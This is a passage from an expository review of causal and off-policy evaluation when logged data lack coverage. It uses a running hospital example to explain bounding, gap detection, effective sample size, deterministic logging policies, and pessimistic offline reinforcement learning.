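They illustrate this with records from Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. From one hour of visits, they simulated a log in which visitors who seemed unlikely to click saw only the more promising articles. They then evaluated policies that would show some of those visitors a wider range of articles, and compared the results with the full random data. Extrapolating with a model alone overestimated the click rate. The smoothness bounds with L = 1 were 74% to 92%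 narrower than the no-assumption bounds, and were widest for the policies for which the model's estimates were least accurate. For a policy with no coverage for about 11% of visits, guaranteeing a click rate of at least 4.5% required assuming that L was at most 0.5.

The bounds depend on how the analyst measures distance. Severity has only two levels in the hospital log, so calling the distance between them one unit is harmless. With age, blood pressure and thirty other measurements, the analyst has to decide how many years of age equal a given change in blood pressure. Having many measurements also puts most patients far from each other, which makes the bounds loose, and it makes the ends of the range harder to estimate. With eight variables, the best possible method needs roughly 32 times as much data to halve its average squared error.

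### Pesticides and blood pressure

Khan and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their bounds, so a reader can't tell how much chance might have shifted them. Koo and colleagues provide these intervals and extend the approach to actions measured as amounts, such as exposures to several pesticides at once. Their policies modify the amounts each person received, for example by cutting one exposure by 10%.

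They first mark out a region where the data are adequate, usually the convex hull of the recorded exposures and personal characteristics. The average outcome under the policy is then a sum of two parts. One comes from people whose modified exposures fall inside the region, and the analyst estimates it in the usual way. For each person who falls outside, the method finds the nearest point inside, called an anchor, and gives the range

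(expected outcome at the anchor) ± L × (distance to the anchor).

Averaging these ranges and adding the first part gives bounds for the whole population under the original policy. The analyst can also shrink the region to exclude places where data are sparse. In the hospital where two severe patients took B, the analyst would then ignore their results and rely on the bound. The range would be wider, but one patient's recovery could no longer decide the ranking.

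The nearest anchors all lie on the edge of the region. Almost no recorded person sits exactly on that edge, so the standard theory for confidence intervals fails. Koo and colleagues move each anchor slightly inward, by an amount that grows with the person's distance from the region. This widens the bounds a little but lets the analyst estimate the anchors' outcomes from people recorded near them. A smaller shift gives tighter bounds but less stable estimates, so Koo and colleagues try several shifts and adjust the final interval to account for trying more than one.

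The method was tested on simulated data with two exposures, under a policy that cut the first by 30% and left the second alone. Some of the resulting combinations were impossible in one version of the data and rare in two others. The new method's 95% intervals contained the true effect at least 95% of the time in every setting. Intervals from an ordinary analysis that assumed positivity contained it between 59% and 97% of the time, and more data did not reliably improve this. Intervals from a trimmed sample contained the effect for the whole population 37% of the time with 500 records and 5% with 5,000, because the extra data narrowed them around the effect for a different group. As the samples grew, the new method's intervals kept shrinking where the combinations were rare, but where they were impossible the width levelled off above zero.

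These simulations used an L informed by the data, and the results were not very sensitive to it. Cutting L to half the correct value reduced the success rate to 97%, and cutting it to a quarter reduced it to 93%. Moderate errors in L therefore seem tolerable when the outcome changes gradually, as it did here, but the simulations provide little evidence about a drug with a sudden toxic threshold.

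The real data came from 259 women in the Salinas Valley. Koo and colleagues asked how the women's risk of high blood pressure would have changed if farms near their homes had used less pesticide. One hypothetical policy cut all seven classes of pesticide by the same percentage. The other cut only neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide whose use rises and falls with that of several other classes.

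Reducing all the exposures together mostly preserves the usual mixture. Even at a 20% reduction, at least 97% of the modified exposures stayed inside the region. The ordinary and bounded analyses gave almost the same intervals, and neither found a clear effect. Reducing neonicotinoids alone by 5% moved a quarter of the women outside the region, and reducing them by 20% moved nearly half.

The two analyses gave different results for that policy. The ordinary analysis found a lower risk of high blood pressure for every reduction of 8% or more. The bounded analysis used L = 0.15, which lets risk change by up to 15 percentage points when one exposure changes by one standard deviation. For reductions of 12% or more, its interval for the change in risk included zero. The ordinary analysis relied on predicted outcomes for combinations of pesticides that hardly any woman in the data had been exposed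 to.

The disagreement reversed for reductions of 4% to 7%, where only the bounded interval excluded zero. That interval included zero at 8% to 10% and excluded it again at 11%, which suggests the result is close to the threshold rather than a firm finding about small reductions. Rudolph and colleagues had earlier analyzed the same cohort but changed the policy instead, leaving a woman's exposure unchanged whenever reducing it would have required extrapolation. They also found no clear effect.

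These results don't establish how neonicotinoids affect blood pressure. Koo and colleagues adjusted only for age and education, and they think some confounding likely remains. Their sample was also too small for the procedure their theory covers, so they used all the data both to fit the models and to draw the region. When they held out part of the data for each step, the intervals were several times wider. Still, the comparison with the ordinary analysis shows that the ordinary analysis's finding depended on extrapolation.

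### Improving a rule that never varies

Some logs have a gap in every situation. Many US courts use risk assessments that turn facts about an arrested person into scores, which help a judge decide whether to release the person before trial. The rule is fixed and uses only recorded facts, so hidden reasons can't influence the scores. But two people with the same facts always get the same scores, so every propensity is one or zero, and reweighting can't evaluate any other rule.

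*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to improve such a rule. The method bounds the expected utility (good outcomes weighed against bad ones) of each alternative and selects the rule with the highest worst-case expected utility.

Imagine a second hospital that gives B to patients with a severity score of 5 or less and A to everyone else. The recovery rate on B falls by two percentage points for each point of severity and reaches 60% at a score of 5. The hospital could consider giving B to some patients with higher scores.

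| Score | Recovery on A | Lowest recovery on B if L = 0.05 | Lowest recovery on B if L = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| 7 | 44% | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% | 30% |
| 9 | 42% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 41% | 35% | 10% |

If recovery on B falls by at most five percentage points for each one-point increase in score, B beats A even in the worst case up to a score of 8, and the method moves the cutoff there. If recovery could fall by ten points, the cutoff moves only to 6. If it could fall by more than 15, the method leaves the rule as it is. The new rule differs from the old one only near the old cutoff, where patients on B have scores close enough for comparison.

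The safety guarantee follows from including the existing rule among the candidates. Its value can be estimated without extrapolation, because the log records what happened under it. Any rule the method selects must do at least as well as the existing rule, even in its own worst case. So if the assumptions about outcomes are right, switching can do harm only through chance errors in the data. Ben-Michael and colleagues limit the probability of ending up with a worse rule by using a cautious band around the estimated outcomes. When the aim is to evaluate a policy rather than choose one, this caution makes the intervals less precise. In the yeast experiment, Khan and colleagues found that they were 40% to 50% wider than their own.

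Choosing by the worst case also favours whatever an institution already does, since only departures from it carry uncertainty. In the first hospital, with no assumption about x, B for all has a worst case of 0.64 and the mixed policy has 0.72, so this method selects the mixed policy. A hospital could instead try to limit regret, the most its choice could fall short of the better policy. The mixed policy could fall short by 12 percentage points, if every severe patient would recover on B, while B for all could fall short by at most eight. Limiting regret therefore favours B for all with the same bounds. Favouring the existing rule is easiest to justify when mistakes are hard to reverse or the rule already works reasonably well.

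Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to data from a field experiment with a pretrial risk assessment. They found that some parts of the assessment could safely classify arrested people as lower risk than they did, across a wide range of ways to weigh the outcomes. For several other parts, they could not tell from the data whether any change would be an improvement.

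## Can the gaps be found, and do offline evaluations reveal them?

Trimming, extrapolating and bounding all assume that the analyst knows where the gap is. A four-row table shows the gap in the hospital log. But with thirty recorded variables, nearly every patient has a unique combination of values, so the analyst needs another way to see where the two drugs overlap.

### Histograms and trees

Analysts usually look for gaps with histograms of propensity scores. They train a program to predict each patient's drug from the medical chart, then plot the predicted probability of B separately for patients who took A and patients who took B. In the hospital log, each histogram has a bar of 400 patients at 0.5. Only the histogram for A has a bar at zero, containing the 200 severe patients.

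Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021) automate this comparison in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*. They divide the scores into 100 bins, mark every bin that contains only one of the two groups, and test whether chance could explain the other group's absence. If severity had no influence on the choice of drug, about 80 of the 400 patients on B would be severe, so the test would flag the empty bin. The method is meant to find rules that forbid a treatment, but a hospital that gave B to 1% of severe patients could produce the same empty bin, and the test would flag that too.

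Wolf and colleagues then fit a decision tree that separates the flagged people from the rest, to describe them in terms of the recorded variables. They stop splitting a branch once 90% of it is flagged, or once it holds less than 1% of all flagged people, and turn what remains into plain rules. They tested this on data from a software company's email campaign. They deleted everyone from the group that had received the email whose profile was 1,500 to 1,800 days old and whose last email was less than 50 days ago. The method found the gap and recovered the rule. This was a fairly easy test, because the gap was defined by simple cutoffs on two variables. Eligibility rules often create gaps like this, but doctors' judgement may not.

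### How many patients is a weighted log worth?

Effective sample size measures how much uneven coverage costs when evaluating a particular policy. According to *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016), it is the number of direct observations of the target policy that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 and *Grand Canonical Generators* (2026) restates, is

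effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

In the version of the log where two severe patients received B, the estimate for giving everyone B uses 400 mild patients with a weight of 2 and two severe patients with a weight of 100. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 21,600, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 ÷ 21,600, or about 46. This means the 1,000 records give about as much information about this policy as 46 equally weighted patients would. A recovery rate of 72% among 46 patients has a standard error of about 0.07, the same as that of the weighted estimate.

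| Severe patients on B | Average weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 20 of 200 | 1.0 | 278 |
| 2 of 200 | 1.0 | 46 |
| 0 of 200 | 0.8 | 400 |

The last row is misleading. Losing the final two patients raises the effective sample size from 46 to 400, even though the log now has no evidence about severe patients on B. The formula measures only how uneven the weights are among the patients in the log. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) makes related criticisms. The formula also ignores the outcome, so the same sample can give a good estimate of one quantity and a very poor estimate of another.

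The average weight still reveals the gap. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* proves that the expected average weight equals one minus the share of the target policy's actions that fall in the gap. In the last row, this is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The theorem concerns the expected average, and the average in a real log can be far from it if a few records carry very large weights. Under the paper's worst-case bound, estimating the expected average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 records if the smallest nonzero propensity is 0.5, but more than seven million if it is 0.01. An average near one is therefore weak reassurance when some propensities are tiny.

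### Why rich records produce near-gaps

Strict overlap, which keeps every propensity between η and 1 − η, limits how well any program can predict the treatment. D'Amour and colleagues also proved that it forces the two treatment groups to be nearly alike on average when there are many variables. If half the patients receive each drug, their result is

average difference in means ≤ √(λ/p) × √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4).

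Here p is the number of recorded variables. The left side is the absolute difference between the two groups' means on each variable, averaged over all the variables. The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix within either group, and it is large when many variables rise and fall together.

For uncorrelated variables with a standard deviation of one, λ is 1. If η is 0.1, the average difference can be at most 0.84 standard deviations with 10 variables, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. A randomised trial would easily stay within these limits, but a log in which doctors steer sicker patients towards one drug probably would not.

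This is because weak clues add up. If each of several independent symptoms is present in 60% of patients on B and 40% of patients on A, one symptom shifts the odds only to 1.5 to 1 in favour of B. Six symptoms shift them to 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, which is a propensity of 0.92 and outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If doctors record 100 such symptoms, a program could identify the drug correctly for about 98% of patients, and only about 6% of patients would have propensities inside that range. Strict overlap caps the total evidence about treatment in a patient's record, so the more variables there are, the less each can contribute on average.

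This also means that trimming can remove many patients. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of patients who remain after trimming is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by the cutoff. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, trimming at 0.1 keeps at most a tenth of the patients.

The bound tightens only if the variables are not too strongly correlated. If 100 lab results all track one underlying severity, λ grows along with p and the limit on the average difference stays about the same. The bound is also easy to meet if doctors base their choice on a few variables and the rest are unrelated to those, because the groups will then be alike on most variables. If the groups differ by more than the bound, some patients will have propensities close to zero or one, but ordinary positivity may still hold because none of those propensities has to be exactly zero or one. So in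 a log that describes each situation in detail, an analyst should expect near-gaps unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove information about treatment choice without bringing back confounding. For example, if the doctor on duty affects which drug a patient gets but is otherwise unrelated to recovery, the analyst can drop the column recording the doctor.

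### Twenty decisions in a row

Sequences of decisions make matching much harder. Suppose the target policy chooses one of two drugs each day, and the doctors in the log make the same choice half the time. A 20-day course of treatment then matches the policy on every day with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and any course that matches gets a weight of about a million.

Positivity holds at every step in this example, but a log of 1,000 courses has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a match. Without one, every weight is zero, and the average weight is the same as if the whole policy lay in a structural gap. If agreement per step rises to 90%, 12% of courses match after 20 steps, but only about one in 38,000 match after 100. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* notes that the variance of learning methods based on such weights grows exponentially with the length of the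 sequence. The paper analyzes only single decisions, which are easier to analyze and have many direct uses in search and recommendation.

### Learning from a log with deficient support

Gaps are more dangerous when a program searches for the best policy than when an analyst evaluates a single policy, because the search can favour a policy whose estimated reward is too high. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, by Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, studies this problem in contextual bandits, where a system sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. A log has deficient support if the policy that produced it never takes some actions in some situations.

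As with the hospital's failure rates, scoring missing actions as zero can make a bad policy look good. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, so zero is the best possible score. If 60% of a policy's actions fall in the gap, it can earn −0.7 on average and still look as good as one that earns −0.1, even with unlimited data.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims compare three remedies. One, which works like the realistic rules described earlier, forbids every action that the logging policy would never take in the situation at hand. This removes the bias, but it rules out such an action even if it worked well in very similar situations. The system must also calculate the logging policy's probabilities for each new case while in use, so developers who have retrained it several times on its own logs must keep every earlier version.

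Another remedy is to fill in rewards for the missing actions, using either the lowest possible reward or a model's prediction. The widely used doubly robust estimator does the latter. For each record, it computes

predicted outcome under the target policy + weight × (recorded outcome − predicted outcome for the logged action),

and then averages the results. The second term corrects the model's errors on actions that appear in the log, but there are no recorded outcomes in the gap to correct it with. With the additive model's 45% recovery rate for severe patients on B, this method gives 0.73 for B for all, whatever the true rate is.

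The remaining option is to consider only policies that take at most a share κ of their actions in the gap, with that share estimated from the average weight. This limits the bias to at most κ times the range of rewards. A κ of 0.02 would let the hospital give B to up to a tenth of its severe patients. But κ limits an average over all patients, so if patients over 80 make up a tenth of the severe group, a policy could give B to all of them and still meet the limit.

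The researchers tested these remedies on image labelling and credit-card data, where they knew the reward of every action, and deleted rarely chosen actions from the log. Forbidding unlogged actions did poorly, possibly because it often excluded the best action. Policy restriction and the doubly robust method both did well. When they removed some input variables from the reward model, the doubly robust method did much worse, but policy restriction was unaffected because it doesn't use a reward model. The researchers recommend policy restriction, especially when the reward model may be wrong.

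### A tight interval around a wrong number

A careful evaluation should at least give a wide interval where the data are thin. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluations on real shopping records can fail to do so.

Their data came from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) had published records from a week when the site used two policies side by side. One recommended items at random, and the other adapted its recommendations to favour items likely to be clicked. An analyst can therefore predict one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the prediction with the actual rate.

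Lee and colleagues estimated the adaptive policy's click rate from a public sample of about 10,000 impressions (times the site showed a visitor an item). A reward model, which predicts clicks and averages the predictions, gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%. The intervals from the weighting estimators were about 20 times wider. The adaptive policy's recorded click rate in the sample was 0.420%, which is below the reward model's interval but within the wider ones.

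The 0.420% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 42 clicks in 10,000 impressions. Saito and colleagues report a click rate of 0.50%, give or take 0.004 percentage points, for the same policy in the full log of about 12 million impressions. The reward model's interval excludes that figure too, but compared with it, the model appears to predict too few clicks instead of too many. So the result is good evidence that the interval was too narrow, but not of which way the model was biased.

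The narrow interval should have been a warning. Even 10,000 direct observations of a click rate near 0.42% would leave a margin of about 0.13 percentage points either way, but the model's margin was 0.018. An interval that narrow must leave out most of the uncertainty about the model itself. With about 80 items and 10,000 random impressions, each item would appear only about 125 times and get less than one click on average. This scarcity was not a structural gap, because the random policy gave every item some chance of appearing.

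Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a dataset for identifying forest types from map features, where complete labels gave the true answer. The policy's true accuracy was 72.9%, but the reward model's interval was 67.9% to 68.8%. The other methods' intervals were about six times wider and included the true value. In simulations, the model's error stayed at about 0.10 even as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 records. The researchers attribute such errors to a badly specified model combined with limited overlap, and say that a richer model could reduce them. A wide interval is safer but often doesn't help with a decision. On the shopping data, the wide interval spanned about 0.8 percentage points, roughly twice the click rate.

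### Logs with no randomness

Many commercial systems always take the action with the highest score, which leaves a gap in every situation, as in the pretrial risk assessments. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) points out that in advertising auctions, ordinary weighting can then never estimate a higher click rate for a new policy than for the old one. It counts clicks only where the new policy would have shown the same ad as the old one, and counts every other case as zero.

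Their solution uses the randomness in rival bids. They estimate how the highest competing score varies from auction to auction, then use this to approximate each ad's chance of being shown under the old and new policies. This requires an accurate model of the competition, and they assume that competition depends only on an ad's score, not on the type of ad or the user. If an ad never won an auction, there are also no clicks to reweight.

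At the South Korean internet company NAVER, Yeom and colleagues compared their estimates with a two-week live experiment. The estimates correctly predicted the direction of the change in click rate 92.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a simpler model of the bids. If there was one comparison a day, that would be 13 of 14 days compared with 11. The average error size was almost the same for both methods, so the evidence for the new method is encouraging but limited.

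*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the randomness of users' clicks. Suppose a site always shows three items in the same order, and users click them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Under a new policy that varies the order, the third item's click probability rises to 0.48. The method weights the reward that follows a click on that item by 0.48 ÷ 0.2 = 2.4, even though the log contains only one order.

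This method is unbiased only if every item that users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, and if what happens after a click, such as a purchase, doesn't depend on the other items shown. The analyst usually has to estimate the click probabilities, including those for orders that the site never showed to that kind of user, so the result partly depends on how well the click model predicts clicks for orders missing from the data. In tests based on video-app data, the method was more accurate than the alternatives but still noticeably biased when both policies were deterministic, because some items had no chance of a click under the old policy.

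Earlier records of the same people can also help. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) calculates weights from a person's past situation instead of the current one. A patient who is severe today may have been mild last week, and some patients who were mild last week received B. The method needs a reward model whose error doesn't depend on today's condition once last week's condition and the drug are fixed. In the hospital, nobody could check this for severe patients on B, because the log has no outcomes for them.

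In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025) use logs from other sites. If another hospital gives B to severe patients, its records could fill the gap. The method groups similar hospitals, pools their data and uses a model to adjust for differences between them. Its estimates are unbiased only if some hospital in the group has tried the treatment and the model gets the differences in outcomes exactly right. Natsubori and colleagues do not expect the model to be that accurate in practice. Their method performed well in tests where up to 80% of the actions were new to the target site. However, the simulated sites differed only in their mix of users and their logging policies, and the same user responded to the same video in the same way at every site. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how the method would handle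 a drug that works differently in two hospitals because the nursing care differs.

An institution can instead add real randomness where it is safe. In a later test of push notifications, Thumbtack, Lee and colleagues' company, picked one of five messages at random 10% of the time. Each message then had at least a 2% chance of being sent to any user, so no weight could exceed 50.

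## What does an offline learner do where it has no data?

An offline reinforcement learner searches a huge number of policies for the one that scores highest, so its scores for untried actions matter even if no person ever proposed those actions. Without some protection, the learner relies on its model's predictions for these actions and tends to choose those whose value the model overestimates.

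### Learning values one step at a time

Over twenty decisions, hardly any course of treatment in the log matches a given policy from start to finish. Value learning gets around this by breaking each course into single steps. The learner estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

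Q(s, a) = average of [reward + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)].

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor, slightly below one, that makes later rewards count for less. The learner starts with arbitrary estimates, computes the right-hand side for each logged step, moves Q(s, a) towards the result and repeats. The log supplies s, a, the reward and s′, but the learner picks a′ itself by taking the action with the highest estimate among all those available in s′, including actions nobody took there.

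Suppose doctors can give severely ill patients treatment A at once or wait a day. Of the patients who get A at once, 40% recover. Patients who wait get worse, the doctors then always give them A, and 30% recover. The log holds hundreds of patients on each path. No patient in the worse condition received treatment B, but the learner's model predicts that 60% of them would recover on it. Ignoring the discount, the learner therefore scores waiting at 0.60 and recommends it, even though only 30% of the logged patients who waited recovered. The missing data on B has made the learner misrank two first-day actions that the log covers well.

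### Why maximising picks out errors

The model could just as easily have guessed too low for B. Then the guess wouldn't have affected the maximum, so it would have done no harm. High and low errors don't cancel, because the learner acts only on the high ones.

If ten untried actions each have a true value of 0, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With 100 untried actions, the highest estimate averages about 2.51.

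Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) show in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that uneven coverage causes the same trouble among actions that do appear in the log. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of N of them has a standard deviation of 1/√N. If the log contains one action with a true value of 0.5 400 times, and ten actions with a true value of 0 once each, a learner that picks the action with the highest average will choose one of the ten worthless actions about 97% of the time. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the same random variation in the data causes both the error in the estimates and the choice of action.

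Later updates pass the error back to earlier steps. If the learner overrates the last decision by 1.54, every option at the previous decision starts out 1.54 too high, and taking the best of ten adds another 1.54. After ten decisions the total is 15.4. If the decisions never end and γ is 0.99, the overestimate levels off at 154.

A learner that can still act would correct this by trying the overrated action, getting a lower reward than it predicted and reducing its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that reward.

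### A robot trained on another robot's records

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a common algorithm at the time in which one neural network estimates Q and another learns to pick actions with a high Q. One agent learned in the usual way, by acting, and produced a log. A second agent learned from the log alone. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

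The experiments used several kinds of log. One held a million steps from an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions while learning, which made the log varied. Another held a million steps from a fully trained expert agent. In a further experiment, two agents learned side by side for a million steps, using the same algorithm and the same growing log, but only one of them chose the actions recorded in it.

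The second agent did much worse than the first in all of these experiments, and in every trial of the side-by-side version. With the expert's log, it failed to learn at all. It soon switched to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. The side-by-side experiment is the most informative because both agents had identical records, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause of the difference. The second agent's inability to try the actions it overrated can explain why it did worse.

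Other results fit this explanation. On two toy tasks, 5,000 steps of random behaviour covered most of what could happen, and DDPG learned well from the log alone. Fujimoto and colleagues also built an algorithm, BCQ, that restricts which actions the learner can choose. A generative model trained on the log proposes ten actions like those logged in similar situations, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the learner picks the one with the highest Q. BCQ matched or beat the agent that produced the log on every task. Allowing larger adjustments on the expert's log lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

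An offline learner can choose badly even when every action in its log is optimal. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two situations and a log of two steps. In the first situation, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to the second situation. There, action 0 earns nothing and leads back to the first. An older method estimates an action's value from logged examples of that action in similar situations. Each action has only one example, so it gets the same value everywhere. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the values are 5.26 for action 1 and 4.74 for action 0. The learner picks action 1 in both situations, although action 1 earns nothing in the second. An analyst makes the same mistake by applying B's success with mild patients to severe ones.

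*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the comparison on Atari video games. It found that existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the log, and that a version of BCQ did best. Later offline methods usually include some protection, most often a form of pessimism.

### Scoring actions by a lower bound

A pessimistic learner ranks actions by a cautious lower estimate instead of their average outcome. For a single decision, the score can be

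score = average recorded outcome − c/√N,

where N is the number of logged examples and c sets the degree of caution. With c = 1 and outcomes of either recovery or no recovery, the penalty is at least two standard errors. The hospital log then gives these scores:

| Condition | Drug | Patients | Average | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 400 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Mild | B | 400 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
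| Severe | A | 200 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Severe | B | 0 | none | none | 0 |

The empty cell gets a score of zero, the lowest possible recovery rate, although an analyst who could defend a smoothness assumption might use a higher bound. The learner then picks B for mild patients and A for severe ones, which is the mixed policy. The additive model predicted a recovery rate of 0.45 for severe patients on B, so a learner that used that prediction would choose B for all patients.

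The penalty also helps keep the learner from choosing a treatment because of a few lucky outcomes. Suppose 2 of the 200 severe patients received B and both recovered. Their average is 1, but the penalty is 1/√2, or 0.71, so B scores 0.29 and the learner still chooses A, which scores 0.33. If 15 severe patients had received B and 9 had recovered, B would score 0.34 and the learner would choose it.

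But this protection depends on c. If c were 0.5, the two lucky patients would give B a score of 0.65, and the learner would recommend it for every severe patient. If c were very large, the learner would pick whichever action was most common, however badly it worked. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) found that a leading pessimistic method was highly sensitive to this setting in a simple test.

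### Pessimism over several decisions

That method is pessimistic value iteration, which Jin and colleagues introduced. It starts at the last decision and works backwards. At each decision it estimates the reward and the value of the next situation, subtracts a penalty and picks the action with the highest result. It then passes that lowered value back to the decision before. When situations and actions form a table, the score is

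Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next situation − β/√(N(s, a) + 1),

where β plays the role of c. The algorithm raises any negative score to zero, the lowest possible total reward, so a pair with no examples scores zero. Learners that can explore often add a bonus of the same form, to encourage themselves to try rare actions. Jin and colleagues simply reverse its sign.

In the waiting example, B on the second day now scores zero. Waiting therefore scores A's 0.30 minus penalties for both days. Treating at once scores 0.40 minus one penalty, so the learner recommends it.

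Counting examples stops working when almost every situation is unique, as with camera images. If values are a weighted sum of known features, a formula can replace the count by measuring how well the log covers the relevant combination of features. Neural networks have no equally reliable formula. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, describes a common workaround that applies the formula to the features in a network's last layer, but the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. Fujimoto and colleagues tried measuring uncertainty by the disagreement among 4 or 10 networks. This made the value estimates more stable, but the agent still departed from the expert's actions.

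### Staying near the logging policy

Many practical methods avoid measuring uncertainty and instead penalise the learned policy for differing from the logging policy. A usual penalty is τ times the average of

log(learned policy's probability of the action ÷ logging policy's probability of it).

With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the logging policy's probability of each action by e^(Q/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. If τ is 0.05, B's five-point advantage among mild patients multiplies their odds of receiving B by e, or about 2.72, which raises their probability of receiving it from 50% to 73%. Severe patients' probability of receiving B stays at zero, whatever the model predicts. This reweighting has the same form as Kennedy's incremental interventions.

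That protection is fragile in practice because the learner usually has to estimate the logging policy. Suppose the estimate gives severe patients a 0.1% chance of B when the truth is zero, and the value model wrongly predicts 90% recovery on B against 40% on A. The learned policy then multiplies the estimated odds of B by e^10, or about 22,000, and gives B to 96% of severe patients. Jiang and Xie point out that a logarithm is a weak penalty. It grows so slowly that a policy can make an action thousands of times more likely and incur only a small penalty.

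### How much coverage a policy needs

The theory measures coverage with the concentrability coefficient:

C(π) is the highest value, over all pairs (s, a), of the share of π's steps at (s, a) divided by the share of the log at (s, a).

For the mixed policy, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 for mild patients on B and 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 for severe patients on A, so C is 2. For the policy that gives everyone B, C is infinite because no severe patients in the log received B. If two had, C would be 0.2 ÷ 0.002 = 100.

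With a single decision, these ratios are the weights that inverse propensity weighting uses. Over many decisions the two differ, because C compares visits to situations, not whole sequences. In an example from Jiang and Xie, the situation never changes and the logging policy picks between two actions at random. The weight of a matching sequence doubles with every step, but C stays at 2. Value learning can use every step that matches, even if the rest of the sequence doesn't.

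Ordinary value learning needs good coverage of every policy it might choose, since a large overestimate for any of them can win. Granted some assumptions about the value model, Jiang and Xie give a guarantee of the form

shortfall ≤ constant × V/(1 − γ) × √(C × log(|F||Π|/δ) ÷ n).

The shortfall is how much worse the learned policy is than the best candidate. V is the largest possible total reward, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, δ is the permitted chance of failure and n is the number of logged steps. C is the highest coefficient among all the candidate policies. A low C is called all-policy concentrability, and it can be impossible to achieve. If every sequence of ten yes-or-no decisions leads to a different place, there are 1,024 paths, and no log can give all of them a coefficient below 1,024.

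Pessimism replaces this C with the coefficient of the one policy used for comparison, which is single-policy concentrability. The argument is short for a single decision. Let R(a) be an action's true value and L(a) its lower bound, and suppose every lower bound is valid. The learner chooses the action with the highest L, so

R(best) − R(chosen) ≤ R(best) − L(chosen) ≤ R(best) − L(best).

A pessimistic learner chooses the action with the highest lower bound on its value. The chosen action is worth at least its own bound, which is at least as high as the best action's bound. The learner can therefore lose at most the amount by which it underestimated the best action, however uncertain it is about poor actions. The same reasoning works with any other action in place of the best one, so the learner can nearly match any policy that the log covers well. It has no guarantee of matching a better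 policy that the log doesn't cover.

### What the guarantees promise

Jin and colleagues extend this argument to sequences. If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, their method satisfies

shortfall ≤ 2 × Σ (average penalty at each step along the best policy's path).

In a tabular problem where actions have fixed results, each penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of logged examples of the best action at that step. Four times as many examples roughly halve the bound on the shortfall, while records of other actions affect it only slightly, through β. This is why a pessimistic learner can outperform the policy that produced the log. It can learn good treatment from doctors who made many poor choices, as long as they also made the good ones often enough.

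The theorem assumes nothing about coverage, but it is of little use when coverage is poor. If the best policy takes an action that never appears in the log, the bound can exceed the largest possible shortfall and so rule nothing out. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this result in the worst case by more than a factor that depends mainly on the number of features and decisions, so the weakness comes mostly from the log rather than from their method.

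How fast the shortfall shrinks depends on how closely the log resembles the best policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, write C* for the best policy's concentrability coefficient. For single decisions in S different situations, with at least two situations and N records, they show that a lower-bound learner has a shortfall of order

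√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N.

If C* is 1, the log came from the best policy and only the S/N term remains, so ten times as much data cuts the shortfall to a tenth. If C* is 2, the same improvement takes about a hundred times as much data. No method can do better in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors, and the learner doesn't need to be given C* in advance.

Pessimism isn't always the best approach. If there is only one situation and the best action makes up more than half the log, copying the most common action works better, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the log grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the lower-bound rule can't be the best method for every value of C* in that setting.

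In the hospital, C* depends on x, the unknown recovery rate of severe patients on B. If x is below 0.40, the mixed policy is best and C* is 2, so the guarantee is strong. If x is above 0.40, giving everyone B is best and C* is infinite. The hospital can rely on doing about as well as the mixed policy in either case, but it can't tell whether that policy is the best available, because the log would look the same.

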